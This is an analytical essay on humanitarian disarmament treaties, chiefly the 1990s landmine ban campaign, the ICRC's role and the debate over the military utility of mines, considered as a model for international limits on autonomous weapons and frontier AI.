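# Humanitarian disarmament campaigns as a model for international limits on AI

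## How weapons are banned or limited by treaty

Humanitarian disarmament is the practice of limiting weapons because of the harm they do to people. Since the 1990s, campaign groups and willing governments have used it to produce three treaties that each ban a weapon outright: the Mine Ban Treaty (1997), the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017). They also produced the Arms Trade Treaty (2013), which regulates sales. The United States, Russia and China have joined none of the three bans. Campaigners against autonomous weapons are now trying the same approach, but it is unclear whether it could limit AI more broadly if the countries that lead in the technology refuse to take part.

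### What a state accepts when it joins

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, contains most of the rules on making and leaving treaties. Negotiators first adopt a text, which settles the wording but does not bind any state. At an international conference, adoption requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

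Signature usually comes next. If the treaty also requires ratification, a state that signs is not yet bound by its obligations, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Ratification is the state's consent to be bound. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can accede instead, which has the same legal effect as ratification. A state that has only signed is called a signatory, and one that has consented to be bound by a treaty in force is called a state party.

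A treaty enters into force on the terms written into it. Drafters commonly require a set number of ratifications, and sometimes also require that a certain category of states be among them. If the treaty sets no terms, every negotiating state has to consent. The choice of terms is important for a coalition that expects the major powers to stay away. Willing states can meet a simple numerical threshold on their own, but if the treaty lists states that must ratify, any one of them can block it permanently.

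A state that wants to join a treaty without accepting every provision can make a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision's effect for that state. Drafters can forbid reservations altogether, and no state may make one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

States can also leave a treaty, either on the terms it sets or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. A state's obligations end on the day its withdrawal takes effect. Five states left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026.

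A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Over time, however, a treaty rule can become custom, a general practice that states accept as law, and so bind states that never joined the treaty. The political scientist Margarita Petrova describes in *Humanitarian Arms Control I* (2025) how provisions of the weapons treaties of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries became custom although some great powers had never ratified them. The United States, for example, never signed the 1899 declarations against asphyxiating gas and expanding bullets.

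### The two rules behind most bans

The legal case for a weapons ban usually starts from international humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Most of the argument relies on two rules in this body of law.

The principle of distinction requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A weapon is therefore unlawful in itself if its user cannot aim it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. Lawyers call such a weapon indiscriminate by nature. Article 51 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions put the protection of civilians from indiscriminate attack into writing and prohibited attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage.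 The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions grew out of this concern. A buried mine can kill a farmer as easily as a soldier, even decades after the war. Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area, and many of them fail to explode on landing and then act like mines.

The rule against superfluous injury mainly protects soldiers. Article 35 of the same Protocol prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The idea dates back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced explosive projectiles under 400 grams on the ground that they needlessly aggravated wounds or made death inevitable. Later bans on expanding bullets (1899), weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect (1980) and blinding lasers (1995) rest on the same idea. What counts as unnecessary suffering remains a matter of judgement. The International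 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the neutral body with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions. Its *Unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury* presents the rule as an attempt to balance humanity against military necessity. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also teaches the laws of war, considers the rule's meaning unclear despite the ICRC's efforts to find objective criteria.

The ICRC considers both rules customary law, and so binding on every state. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *General Principles on the Use of Weapons (Rules 70–71)*, found enough state practice to treat the superfluous-injury rule as customary in civil wars as well as wars between states. Petrova explains that treaties against particular weapons are still useful because the general rules name no weapons, each case needs its own assessment, and governments disagree about what counts as excessive.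 A specific ban settles the question for that weapon, but only among the states that ratify it.

Not every treaty bans a weapon altogether. The ICRC (2017) distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in all circumstances, such as chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines, from weapons whose use the law restricts in certain situations, such as air-dropped incendiary bombs.

### Disarmament for people and arms control between rivals

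During the Cold War, arms control mostly meant the United States and the Soviet Union bargaining over nuclear weapons to make war between them less likely, or at least less destructive. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a study from a Canadian peace research group, calls this aim strategic stability and gives as examples the 1963 agreement on a hotline and the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Each side accepted limits because the other did, so each wanted verification that would expose cheating early.

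*Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, defines humanitarian disarmament as an effort to reduce the human suffering and environmental damage that arms cause "through the establishment and implementation of norms". The landmine and cluster munition treaties forbid their members to use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons. They also add duties that arms agreements between the superpowers did not contain, such as clearing contaminated land and helping victims. The treaties have almost no verification, though states file annual reports and campaign groups investigate and publish what they find. Much of the pressure to comply therefore comes from stigma, the social and political disapproval that discourages using, making or financing a weapon. Campaigners hope that stigma will also restrain governments that have not joined the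 treaties.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself. This rule suits a pact between rivals, where one side's cheating removes the other's reason to hold back. But a breach does not release the other parties from provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character. Whether a weapons ban counts as such a provision is debatable, but humanitarian disarmament is supposed to work the same way. A government is meant to give up landmines because of what they do to people, whatever its neighbour does.

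Each approach has its critics. The superpowers' arsenals peaked at some 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and Petrova notes that they acquired more than half of these after arms control efforts began in the early 1960s. Critics therefore regard much of that effort as a failure. Promises without inspection carry a risk that Project Ploughshares identifies in voluntary commitments: they may encourage defection in an insecure environment, especially where cheating brings a large military advantage and outsiders cannot easily check compliance. A binding treaty with weak verification shares part of that problem. The two traditions also overlap, since both humanitarian revulsion and strategic interest drove the bans on biological and chemical weapons.

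### Where states negotiate

The forum where a treaty is negotiated determines who can block it. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 member states, and it and its predecessors produced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the biological and chemical weapons conventions. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, is a framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Both the Conference and the CCW work by consensus, which diplomats in many forums read as unanimity, so a single objecting government can stop a decision.

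Petrova writes that before the Second World War, states mostly made the laws of war by majority decision. In the 1970s, Sweden and a group of neutral and non-aligned states tried to write bans on particular conventional weapons into the Additional Protocols. The major powers blocked this, and the subject moved to separate talks. Those talks produced the CCW, which joined humanitarian rules to the decision procedure of Cold War arms control. Petrova calls it an uneasy compromise. States in the CCW banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in war, but could not agree on a full ban on anti-personnel mines. The Conference on Disarmament has stagnated since the mid-1990s.

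There is still a case for consensus, because a state that helped write a rule and could have blocked it has less excuse for ignoring it. Project Ploughshares acknowledges that treaties adopted by consensus may attract more members and better compliance at the start, while treaties adopted without it may contain stronger restrictions and have wider effects on what governments regard as acceptable.

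The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so the major powers can be outvoted. It mandated the negotiations on both the Arms Trade Treaty and the nuclear weapons ban. But its resolutions do not become treaties by themselves, and a large majority can still send a subject back to a forum where one state can block it. In December 2025, for example, the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution that called on the CCW's members to finish their discussions on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations".

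Governments can also negotiate outside the UN's disarmament bodies in a standalone process, a series of conferences hosted by willing states and open to any state that accepts the goal. The landmine and cluster munition treaties were negotiated this way, in cities such as Oslo, Vienna and Dublin. UN agencies still took part, and the Secretary-General holds the treaties' official documents. A standalone process removes the veto, but the governments that would have used it may not attend. The process can also look illegitimate. The European Union's attempt at a code of conduct for outer space failed partly because many states, especially in the global South, objected to a process outside the UN that they saw as closed to them.

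### The parts of a coalition

Campaign groups usually supply the evidence of a weapon's harm and the demand that governments act. Their aid workers, doctors and human rights investigators work where the weapon has been used, so they can compile casualty figures and put a simple request to governments. Petrova stresses that this shifts the burden of proof. Once campaigners had set out the harm from landmines, governments that wanted to keep the mines had to show that they were indispensable. The same organisations monitor compliance after a treaty enters into force, which makes the system vulnerable when their funding falls. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reports that funding for humanitarian organisations fell by more than 30 percent between 2024 and 2025, and campaigners told its researchers that they had lost research and travel as a result. The clinic's guide draws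 on interviews with fourteen campaigners and aims to help their movement, so it is a better source on how campaigns work than on how much they achieve.

Only governments can make treaties, so a campaign needs a core group of a few states to convene the meetings, draft the text and steer the talks. These have tended to be middle powers such as Canada, Norway and Austria, which have diplomatic influence but cannot dominate militarily. They pay for conferences and can lobby other governments as equals.

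The ICRC brings legal authority and the experience of its surgeons and field staff. It convenes experts and proposes wording for new rules, and because it is neutral, governments that distrust campaigners will listen to it. UN agencies have helped with ideas and support. The UN Development Programme argued in 1994 that security should mean the safety of ordinary people as well as territory, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, backed the landmine campaign from 1993.

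Survivors also take part, and not only as witnesses. Delegates had to discuss fuse design in front of people who had lost legs to the weapon. Harvard's clinic wants affected communities to help decide the remedies, and considers their access to meetings essential to the method. Tighter visa rules, particularly for the United States, have made it harder for them to attend.

### Three kinds of limit on AI

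Proposals to limit AI by treaty fall into at least three groups, and the law and coalitions described so far suit some much better than others.

Limits on autonomous weapons are the closest match to international limits on AI. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines these as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention after a person has activated them. The weapon strikes when a sensor detects something that fits a general target profile, such as the heat or radar signature of a vehicle. The definition does not require AI. It covers landmines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and the guns that ships use against incoming missiles, but not software that only advises a human commander.

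The ICRC wants to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons. The first is weapons whose workings and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. This prohibition would apply the rule against indiscriminate weapons to machine learning. The second is weapons aimed at people, because a sensor cannot reliably tell a soldier raising a rifle from one raising his hands to surrender. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes restrictions, including limits on targets, duration and area, and a requirement that a human be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

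Limits on AI in nuclear command would keep automated systems out of the decision to launch, or out of parts of the warning and communication chain that leads to it. Only states with nuclear weapons could break such a rule. A coalition of other states can demand it but has nothing of its own to give up, so an agreement would probably look more like earlier arms control agreements between rivals. Compliance would be difficult to check because the software would be inside each side's most secret systems.

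Limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, would restrict what developers may build, whether or not armed forces want it. The two rules from the laws of war give little help here because they govern weapons and armed conflict, and a company that trains a general-purpose model in peacetime is not obviously involved in either. The 1993 chemical weapons convention is a partial precedent. It forbids the use of toxic chemicals for anything but peaceful purposes, so it can cover substances that industry also needs. But it leaves the chemicals themselves legal, while some proposals for frontier AI would forbid the capability itself.

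Project Ploughshares argues that treaties made without the key states have built on well-established humanitarian norms and existing restrictions on distinct types of weapon. Norms for emerging technologies are only beginning to form, and it concludes that talks should include the states with the core technical capabilities. It was writing about military technology in general, but the argument is if anything stronger for frontier AI, because companies in a few countries hold most of the capability.

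## 1991–1996: the landmine campaign and the Red Cross

Armies first used anti-personnel mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing anti-tank mines. By the early 1990s, armies and rebel groups were laying anti-personnel mines haphazardly in countries such as Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia. The movement to ban them started among the people who treated the injured and cleared the mines, and it relied heavily on their records.

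### What field doctors counted

In March 1991 the American orthopaedic surgeon James Cobey travelled to Cambodia with Eric Stover, a human rights investigator, and Rae McGrath, founder of the British demining charity Mines Advisory Group. Cobey describes their method in Physicians for Human Rights' *Our Work Isn't Finished Yet* (2017). He went through about two years of surgical logbooks in government, charity and Red Cross hospitals, counted the mine injuries, and scaled up the count using estimates of the number of hospitals and the population. He estimated that one Cambodian in 236 had reached a hospital with a mine injury, a rough figure that left out everyone who died in the fields. The report that followed, Human Rights Watch's *The Coward's War*, concluded that the CCW's 1980 protocol on mines had failed to protect civilians, and called for a ban.

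ICRC surgeons were reaching similar conclusions from treating patients. Coupland and Korver (1991), in *Injuries from antipersonnel mines*, analysed 757 patients from two ICRC hospitals and sorted their injuries into three patterns. Some patients had stepped on a buried mine, others had been hit by fragments from a mine that went off nearby, and others had been handling a mine when it exploded. A later study of bomb injuries, *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*, calls this clinical description an important basis of the campaign for a ban.

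By 1994 the ICRC had detailed records on 3,264 mine patients from the wars in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Sudan. Coupland and Russbach (1994), in *Victims of Antipersonnel Mines*, reported that surgeons had amputated one leg from 1,284 of these patients (39.3 percent) and both legs from another 110. They used the share of patients who were female, under 16 or over 50, which was 32.4 percent, to indicate how many were noncombatants. This measure probably undercounts civilians because it treats every man between 16 and 50 as a fighter. The sample was also far from complete. The two doctors thought that ICRC hospitals admitted fewer than a tenth of Afghan mine victims.

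Campaigners often claimed more than these records supported. They commonly said that more than 100 million mines lay in the ground and that most victims were civilians. In the *British Medical Journal*, Chris Giannou, the medical coordinator of the ICRC's own campaign, called both claims fictions and pointed out that nobody knew how many mines there were (Giannou 1997, *Antipersonnel landmines*). The ICRC had itself used the 100 million figure two years earlier. There was solid evidence that mines maimed large numbers of people, but the global totals were closer to guesses, though they don't seem to have harmed the campaign much.

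### A coalition without a head office

Several charities began discussing a joint campaign in 1991. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *a campaign to sweep away danger* credits the German health charity Medico International with starting the effort that year. In October 1992, Medico and five other organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The other five were Handicap International, a French charity that fitted artificial limbs; the Mines Advisory Group; Human Rights Watch; Physicians for Human Rights; and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. According to the Nobel Prize's *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, they wanted a ban on using, making, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines, and more money for clearance and victims.

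Jody Williams, an American activist, coordinated the campaign and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, considers the campaign's loose structure a core strength. The founders set up no secretariat or central office, so that members would have to do the work themselves. The groups met regularly to agree on a strategy and on steps they thought achievable. Each organisation and national campaign then chose the work that suited its mandate and its country's politics.

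The campaign's members contributed in different ways. Physicians for Human Rights recruited the American Medical Association and dozens of other health bodies. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation studied the social and economic effects of mines in four countries. According to Kamnerdrat's *From Landmines to Algorithms* (2026), the veterans' group and Human Rights Watch also published technical analyses questioning whether mines had much tactical value, a subject on which governments had controlled information. Survivors such as Tun Channareth of Cambodia spoke directly to diplomats.

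Most early members were in rich countries that produced mines. Membership broadened as campaigns formed in the countries where the mines lay, and the steering committee added the Afghan, Cambodian, Kenyan and South African campaigns in 1996 and 1997. By then the network had more than 1,000 member groups in over 60 countries. The campaign ran mostly on fax and telephone until well into 1996, and Williams rejects the popular idea that email made its growth possible. She attributes its close relations with governments to face-to-face meetings.

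### The Red Cross calls for a ban

The ICRC was not a member of the campaign and had a different kind of standing with governments, which take part in the conferences of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. The Movement's statutes give the ICRC the task of spreading knowledge of the laws of war and preparing "any development thereof". Maresca and Maslen, in *The Banning of Anti-Personnel Landmines*, emphasise this mandate because it made work on a new weapons treaty an ordinary part of the ICRC's job. The ICRC had prepared the drafts of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and its expert meetings in the 1970s laid the groundwork for the CCW.

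The Red Cross started by gathering opinions. In April 1993 its medical division brought 60 military officers, diplomats, doctors, lawyers and deminers to Montreux, Switzerland. It also invited mine manufacturers, who did not reply. The participants concluded that finding and removing a mine cost 100 times as much as buying and laying it, but they disagreed about the remedy. Several thought only a total ban would work. Others wanted to begin by banning mines that metal detectors could not find or that had no self-destruct mechanism.

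In January 1994 the ICRC consulted military experts on anti-personnel mines. Coupland and Russbach report that the experts generally considered the mines necessary, because any substitute would need more resources and put more soldiers at risk, but also acknowledged the enormous harm that uncontrolled use had caused. The following month, the ICRC's president, Cornelio Sommaruga, called for a total ban.

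He later explained the decision in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Red Cross Opposes a Partial Ban on Land Mines*: "We were pushed by our delegates in the field." Governments were slower to move. In October 1994 Sommaruga met the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, but failed to persuade him. Sheridan (1994) reported in *Britain helps to block a global ban on mines* that the ICRC then had to treat a ban as a long-term aim and push for lesser measures, starting with self-destruct mechanisms. Sommaruga said people had all too often called his idea "utopian".

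### Why campaigners rejected better mines

A self-destructing mine blows itself up after a set period, and a self-deactivating one stops working when a component such as its battery runs down. Britain was ready to require self-destruct mechanisms in all anti-personnel mines. The mechanisms appealed because armies could keep a defensive weapon they valued and farmers would, in theory, get their fields back within weeks.

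McGrath replied that the mechanisms did not always work and called British policy "totally manufacturer-led". Sheridan noted that British companies could be among the leaders in the business if the law required "smart" mines.

Sommaruga's objection was more political. Only countries with advanced industries could make such mines, so a partial ban would take a cheap weapon from poor states while leaving rich ones with an expensive version. He expected the excluded states to refuse to ratify. He also thought a partial ban would be harder to police, because inspectors would have to decide which mines counted as detectable. Under a total ban, any anti-personnel mine found in an army's stores is grounds to suspect a breach.

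The ICRC accepted that self-destructing mines could reduce casualties if states prohibited the older types and backed the ban with strict verification and sanctions, but no such agreement was in prospect.

A total ban agreed among governments could reduce the supply of factory-made mines, but it could not make rebel groups give them up. The Montreux experts had observed that irregular forces used mines widely and did not think the rules applied to them. The case for a total ban was therefore stronger as a way to change what armies and their suppliers regarded as normal than as a promise that mines would disappear.

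### How the CCW produced a weak protocol

France asked in February 1993 for a conference to review the CCW, which gave the campaign a place to argue its case. But SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, counted only 57 states that had ratified the convention by the end of 1995, and the badly mined countries of Afghanistan, Angola, Cambodia, Mozambique and Somalia were not among them. When the conference opened in Vienna in September 1995, the parties could not agree on mines and postponed the subject to two sessions in Geneva the following year.

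The ICRC responded on 22 November 1995 by launching an international media campaign to stigmatise the mines. A London agency designed the advertisements, and Desmond Tutu and several Nobel Peace laureates supported the campaign. As the ICRC (1995) reported, Sommaruga blamed the stalemate on military powers that would not give up the weapon and said the solution would have to rely on "the dictates of the public conscience". The phrase had legal weight because it comes from the Martens clause, a provision dating from 1899 which says that people in war remain under the protection of humanity and public conscience where no treaty covers their case.

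The ICRC had condemned weapons before, including poison gas, but Maresca and Maslen write that it had never campaigned on this scale. National Red Cross societies distributed the ICRC's material, and its field offices hosted hundreds of journalists and officials, as well as Princess Diana on her visit to Angola. Media companies donated advertising space worth an estimated $3 million or more, which could have reached over 700 million people.

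The parties finally adopted an amended mines protocol by consensus on 3 May 1996. The United Nations' *Further Restrictions on Anti-Personnel Land-Mines Adopted by Review Conference on Injurious Weapons* (1996) describes its terms. Anti-personnel mines made after 1 January 1997 had to contain at least eight grams of iron, or an equivalent, so that deminers could detect them. At least 90 percent of mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery had to self-destruct within 30 days, and a back-up feature had to ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still worked after 120 days. Mines laid by hand outside marked areas had to meet the same standard. Of 10,000 scattered mines that met this standard, up to 1,000 could still be live after 30 days and up to ten after 120 days.

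States could delay compliance until late 2007, nine years after the protocol entered into force in December 1998. Long-lived mines remained legal in marked and guarded minefields. The protocol defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily" designed to be set off by a person, which left room for argument about mines with more than one purpose. The protocol did not provide for independent verification.

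The protocol had defenders. It extended the rules to civil wars, where much of the harm was occurring, and prohibited transfers of undetectable mines. Johan Molander, the Swedish diplomat who presided over the conference, favoured a total ban but thought the text would save lives. He explained its limits by saying that most of the parties probably opposed a ban and that many considered the mines "an indispensable military asset", according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996). The United States expected substantially fewer civilian casualties if states widely observed the protocol, but regretted that it did not provide for compliance investigations.

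The ICRC's delegate called the limits on mine use "woefully inadequate" and warned that they would encourage the production of a new generation of mines. *Third Session of the Review Conference of States Parties* (1996), published in the ICRC's journal, predicted that the protocol was unlikely to reduce casualties significantly.

By this time, support for a total ban was growing much faster than states could revise the convention. According to the UN Secretary-General, 14 countries supported a ban when the conference opened in Vienna, and 34 did seven months later. Britain committed to a ban in April 1996, only 18 months after Hurd had turned Sommaruga down. Yet the next review might not take place until 2001, and the Secretary-General cited estimates that mines would kill another 50,000 people in the meantime. Ireland's delegate, Anne Anderson, said her government had accepted the text because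 it was the most that states could obtain by consensus. Governments that wanted a stronger agreement had to negotiate it under rules that did not require consensus.

The campaign had prepared for this. Williams describes several meetings in Geneva that spring between campaigners and governments that supported a ban. The meetings were tentative at first, and some campaigners worried that the governments would take over the effort and weaken it. On the day the conference adopted the protocol, Canada offered to host a meeting for supporters of a total ban. Maslen and Herby, who were both on the ICRC's legal staff, write in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that Canada wanted to sustain momentum that might otherwise have slowed. The meeting took place in Ottawa that October.

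### The reach of the ICRC's authority

Several things gave the ICRC authority in this period. It treated the wounded from all sides, so governments could not easily dismiss its figures as propaganda. Its lawyers knew the treaties because it had helped draft many of them, and its contacts with armed forces let it question officers about how they used mines. Campaigning publicly against a weapon that most military powers wanted to keep put some strain on its neutrality, but that neutrality is between the sides in a war, and a ban would apply to all of them.

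Critics could reasonably object that none of this qualified the ICRC to judge what a country needs for its defence. The ICRC went beyond medicine and law when it claimed, for example, that the consequences of mines far outweighed their "limited military advantage".

The ICRC made that claim after its own military experts had called the mines necessary, and it tried to support the claim with a 1996 study of how armies had actually used them. When The Christian Science Monitor asked Sommaruga how he would justify a ban to an army officer in Finland, he suggested anti-vehicle mines and unspecified "other solutions of defense", and added that one had to be ambitious.

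The laws of war require a balance between military necessity and suffering, so the ICRC, as a body charged with developing them, had to take some view of both. Armies were not neutral judges either. Coupland and Russbach complained that military doctors who wrote about mine injuries considered them only as combat casualties, which helped to hide the civilian toll. Even so, the ICRC was much more authoritative on what mines did to people than on whether a particular border could be defended without them. In June 2025 its president warned governments that civilians would suffer if states abandoned the landmine treaty, but five states, including Finland, still left it.

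The ICRC had far less field evidence on nuclear weapons than on landmines, and it faced a much stronger security objection. One of its doctors, Marcel Junod, had seen Hiroshima in 1945, but it had no hospital records of recent victims. In April 2010 its president, Jakob Kellenberger, called for an end to the era of nuclear weapons. He found it hard to see how any use of them could comply with the laws of war, and he stressed how little anyone could do to help survivors. The wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement adopted a resolution on eliminating the weapons in 2011. Docherty, a Harvard lawyer who took part in the negotiations on the nuclear ban, argues that treating the weapons as a humanitarian issue revolutionised the diplomatic debate. But none of the nuclear-armed states joined those negotiations. The law was also less settled than it was for mines. In 1996 the International Court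 of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake.

The ICRC's 2021 call to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest relied even more on legal reasoning. The ICRC had no equivalent of the surgeons' 3,264 mine patients, so it argued mostly about what a commander can foresee and control. Kamnerdrat notes that opponents of a ban have used this lack of visible harm to dismiss campaigners' warnings as futuristic. Autonomous weapons were still clearly within the ICRC's mandate because they are meant for use in war.

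The statutes do not give the ICRC the same role in AI development outside armed conflict, because they refer only to humanitarian law "applicable in armed conflicts". The ICRC also has no patients or field staff who could inform it about most of the dangers that people attribute to frontier AI. A coalition seeking limits on such systems would need another body that governments trust to assess the harm and propose the rules.

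## 1995–1997: whether only weapons of little military use get banned

Sceptics of humanitarian disarmament often attribute its successes to the choice of weapon, arguing that governments gave up landmines because their armies could spare them. In *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, Horowitz and Macdonald (2017) credit the campaign's leadership, publicity and legal arguments, but think it may have mattered more that armed forces, especially those of the major powers, did not see mines as necessary. By the 1990s, newer technologies could protect borders and slow troops better than mines, except perhaps in Korea. If Horowitz and Macdonald are right, the landmine ban is a poor guide to weapons that armies badly want, and perhaps a worse one to frontier AI, which governments also want for their economies.

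### What the claim means

Governments negotiate on the basis of a weapon's perceived utility, which is what officers and defence ministries believe it adds in battle. This can differ from its actual utility. Substitutes also matter, because an army can give up a very useful weapon if it has another way to do the same job, though a poorer army may not have one.

The claim becomes circular if the only evidence that a weapon was useless is that states agreed to ban it. Testing it requires a measure of the weapon's military utility from before the ban and a definition of a successful ban. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count an agreement as successful only if it restrains states' behavior. They quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who finds it hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon have not ratified it. By her standard,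 the landmine ban's success is open to dispute.

Crootof and another legal scholar, Sean Watts, studied past attempts at arms control and concluded that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important influence on whether limits succeed. Scharre and Lamberth agree that military value matters most, but they weigh it against how horrible a weapon seems. They call it "oversimplified" to suggest that states cannot ban weapons that have military value.

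### The Red Cross tests the military case

In 1994 the ICRC called for a ban on anti-personnel mines, against the view of the military experts it had consulted. It then commissioned a study of how the mines had performed in war. The study, *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), covers 26 conflicts since 1940. Its main author was Patrick Blagden, a British brigadier who had worked in combat engineering and weapons research before advising the UN on demining. He relied on open sources, including a historian's search of major military libraries, and on accounts from serving and retired officers.

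Blagden found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Iraq laid an estimated nine million mines of all types in Kuwait, yet an American division that had expected to need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions did it in two. In Rhodesia, guerrillas with shovels could cross a 25-metre border minefield in about two hours, and they kept crossing after the army widened it to two kilometres. Mines were most effective at terrorising civilians and keeping them off their land. Blagden allowed that mines had marginal tactical value in some circumstances, but a minefield needed constant observation and covering fire, which few armies could sustain.

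Eight officers from eight countries, including Blagden, met in Geneva in February 1996 and unanimously endorsed the study's conclusions, including its call for a ban. By August 1997, 55 officers from 19 countries supported the conclusions. They included former chiefs of staff and a former commander of British forces in the Gulf, but nobody from the United States, Russia or China. Ten officers, including some from the United States and Ukraine, reaffirmed the study in Nairobi in 2004, according to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel landmines, Friend or Foe?*, a record of their review. These endorsements show that respected soldiers could support a ban, but they are not a survey of military opinion.

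The ICRC invited corrections and printed one from Australia's defence minister, Ian McLachlan. He rejected the study's claim that Australian forces in Vietnam had not kept full records of their minefields. He said Australian engineers had fenced, marked and recorded the minefields, then cleared them before leaving. But Tollefsen and Evans (2025), who both work for the ICRC, report in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* that mines from one 11-kilometre Australian barrier minefield killed 55 Australian soldiers and injured some 250 between 1967 and 1971.

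A more serious objection is that the study judged mines by too high a standard. Few weapons decide a war by themselves, and armies did not expect mines to. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* describes their tactical purpose as protecting troops from an advance or steering the enemy into fields of fire. Sir Hugh Beach, a retired British general who supported the ban, said that anti-personnel mines made anti-tank minefields marginally more useful, an effect he called "not negligible". Blagden also found that military historians had seldom recorded the effects of anti-personnel mines separately from those of anti-tank mines, so the lack of recorded benefits is only weak evidence that anti-personnel mines were ineffective.

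Canada's defence department reached a more qualified view after the country had signed the treaty. Roy and Friesen (1999), in *Historical Uses of Antipersonnel Landmines*, agreed that the mines did not win wars and that determined attackers could get through them. They thought that tanks, aircraft, artillery and machine guns together could do the mines' job at least as well. But they found that mines had hampered movement at the lower levels of command and affected the pace of operations, and that casualty figures did not reflect much of the mines' psychological effect.

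Casualty figures from Vietnam suggest that mines were useful there. Mines and booby traps caused up to 11 percent of American deaths in action and up to 15 percent of the wounded, compared with less than 4 percent in the Second World War and Korea. The Viet Cong could not replace them with air power and massed artillery. The evidence supports the claim that well-equipped armies could manage without anti-personnel mines, but not the broader claim that the mines had no military use.

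### The American argument over Korea

The US Army maintained that mines saved American lives and acted as a "force multiplier", allowing a smaller force to do more. This argument was hardest to dispute in Korea. Congress passed a law in 1996 that would have stopped American forces from using anti-personnel mines for a year from 1999, but it exempted international borders and demilitarised zones such as the one between the two Koreas.

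In a 1994 study for the Pentagon, the Institute for Defense Analyses tried to specify when anti-personnel mines would be too valuable to consider limiting. According to the ICRC's summary, attackers would have to reach the defenders' close-in positions, leave their vehicles to assault on foot, and manoeuvre separately from their armour. The institute doubted that one could safely assume all three conditions would hold in future wars.

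Korea had come closer to these conditions than most places, because North Korean and Chinese forces attacked largely on foot in 1951–53. The record of that war supports both sides. UN forces considered minefields a vital part of their defences, and Roy and Friesen found that mines worked well as a supplement to barbed wire, flares and gunfire. But Chinese infantry crossed the minefields in mass attacks and dug up UN mines for their own use. UN soldiers also wandered into their own side's minefields, and some patrols were afraid to use the safe lanes.

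Senior American soldiers disagreed about how useful mines were. Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, said he knew of no case in Korea, Southeast Asia, Panama or the Gulf in which American mines had truly channelled the enemy. In April 1996 a group of retired generals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, urged President Clinton in an open letter to support a ban. The ban therefore had support from people with long military experience, not only from civilians. But retired generals were no longer responsible for defending Seoul. A commander who expects a surprise attack may value even a few hours' delay, so the finding that mines have never decided a war does not settle whether he needs them.

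### The ban on blinding lasers

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans the use and transfer only of weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use lasers to measure distance, aim weapons or dazzle an enemy temporarily.

Natalie Nunn, a lawyer who specialises in the laws of war, considers the ban on blinding lasers a strong precedent for regulating autonomous weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), she argues that states saw the capability emerging, rejected its defining effect, and banned it before armies came to depend on it, while still allowing other uses of lasers. By contrast, she says, states tried to restrict mines only after armies had stockpiled them and included them in their plans.

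Horowitz and Macdonald are more doubtful because autonomous weapons are a much broader category. Scharre and Lamberth think the laser ban has worked remarkably well so far, but partly because armies gave up so little by accepting it. A laser that only dazzles temporarily can put a soldier out of action in much the same way, so armies had a substitute from the start.

The protocol is good evidence that states can draw a workable line between banned and permitted uses of a technology with many legitimate uses, but much weaker evidence that they would give up something they need. No one can know how many armies would have deployed blinding lasers without the protocol, so the absence of blinded soldiers doesn't show how much the ban restrained them.

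Acting early can make a ban easier or harder. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a new weapon has no established place in an army and may have few defenders there, but governments may hesitate to give it up before they know what it could do.

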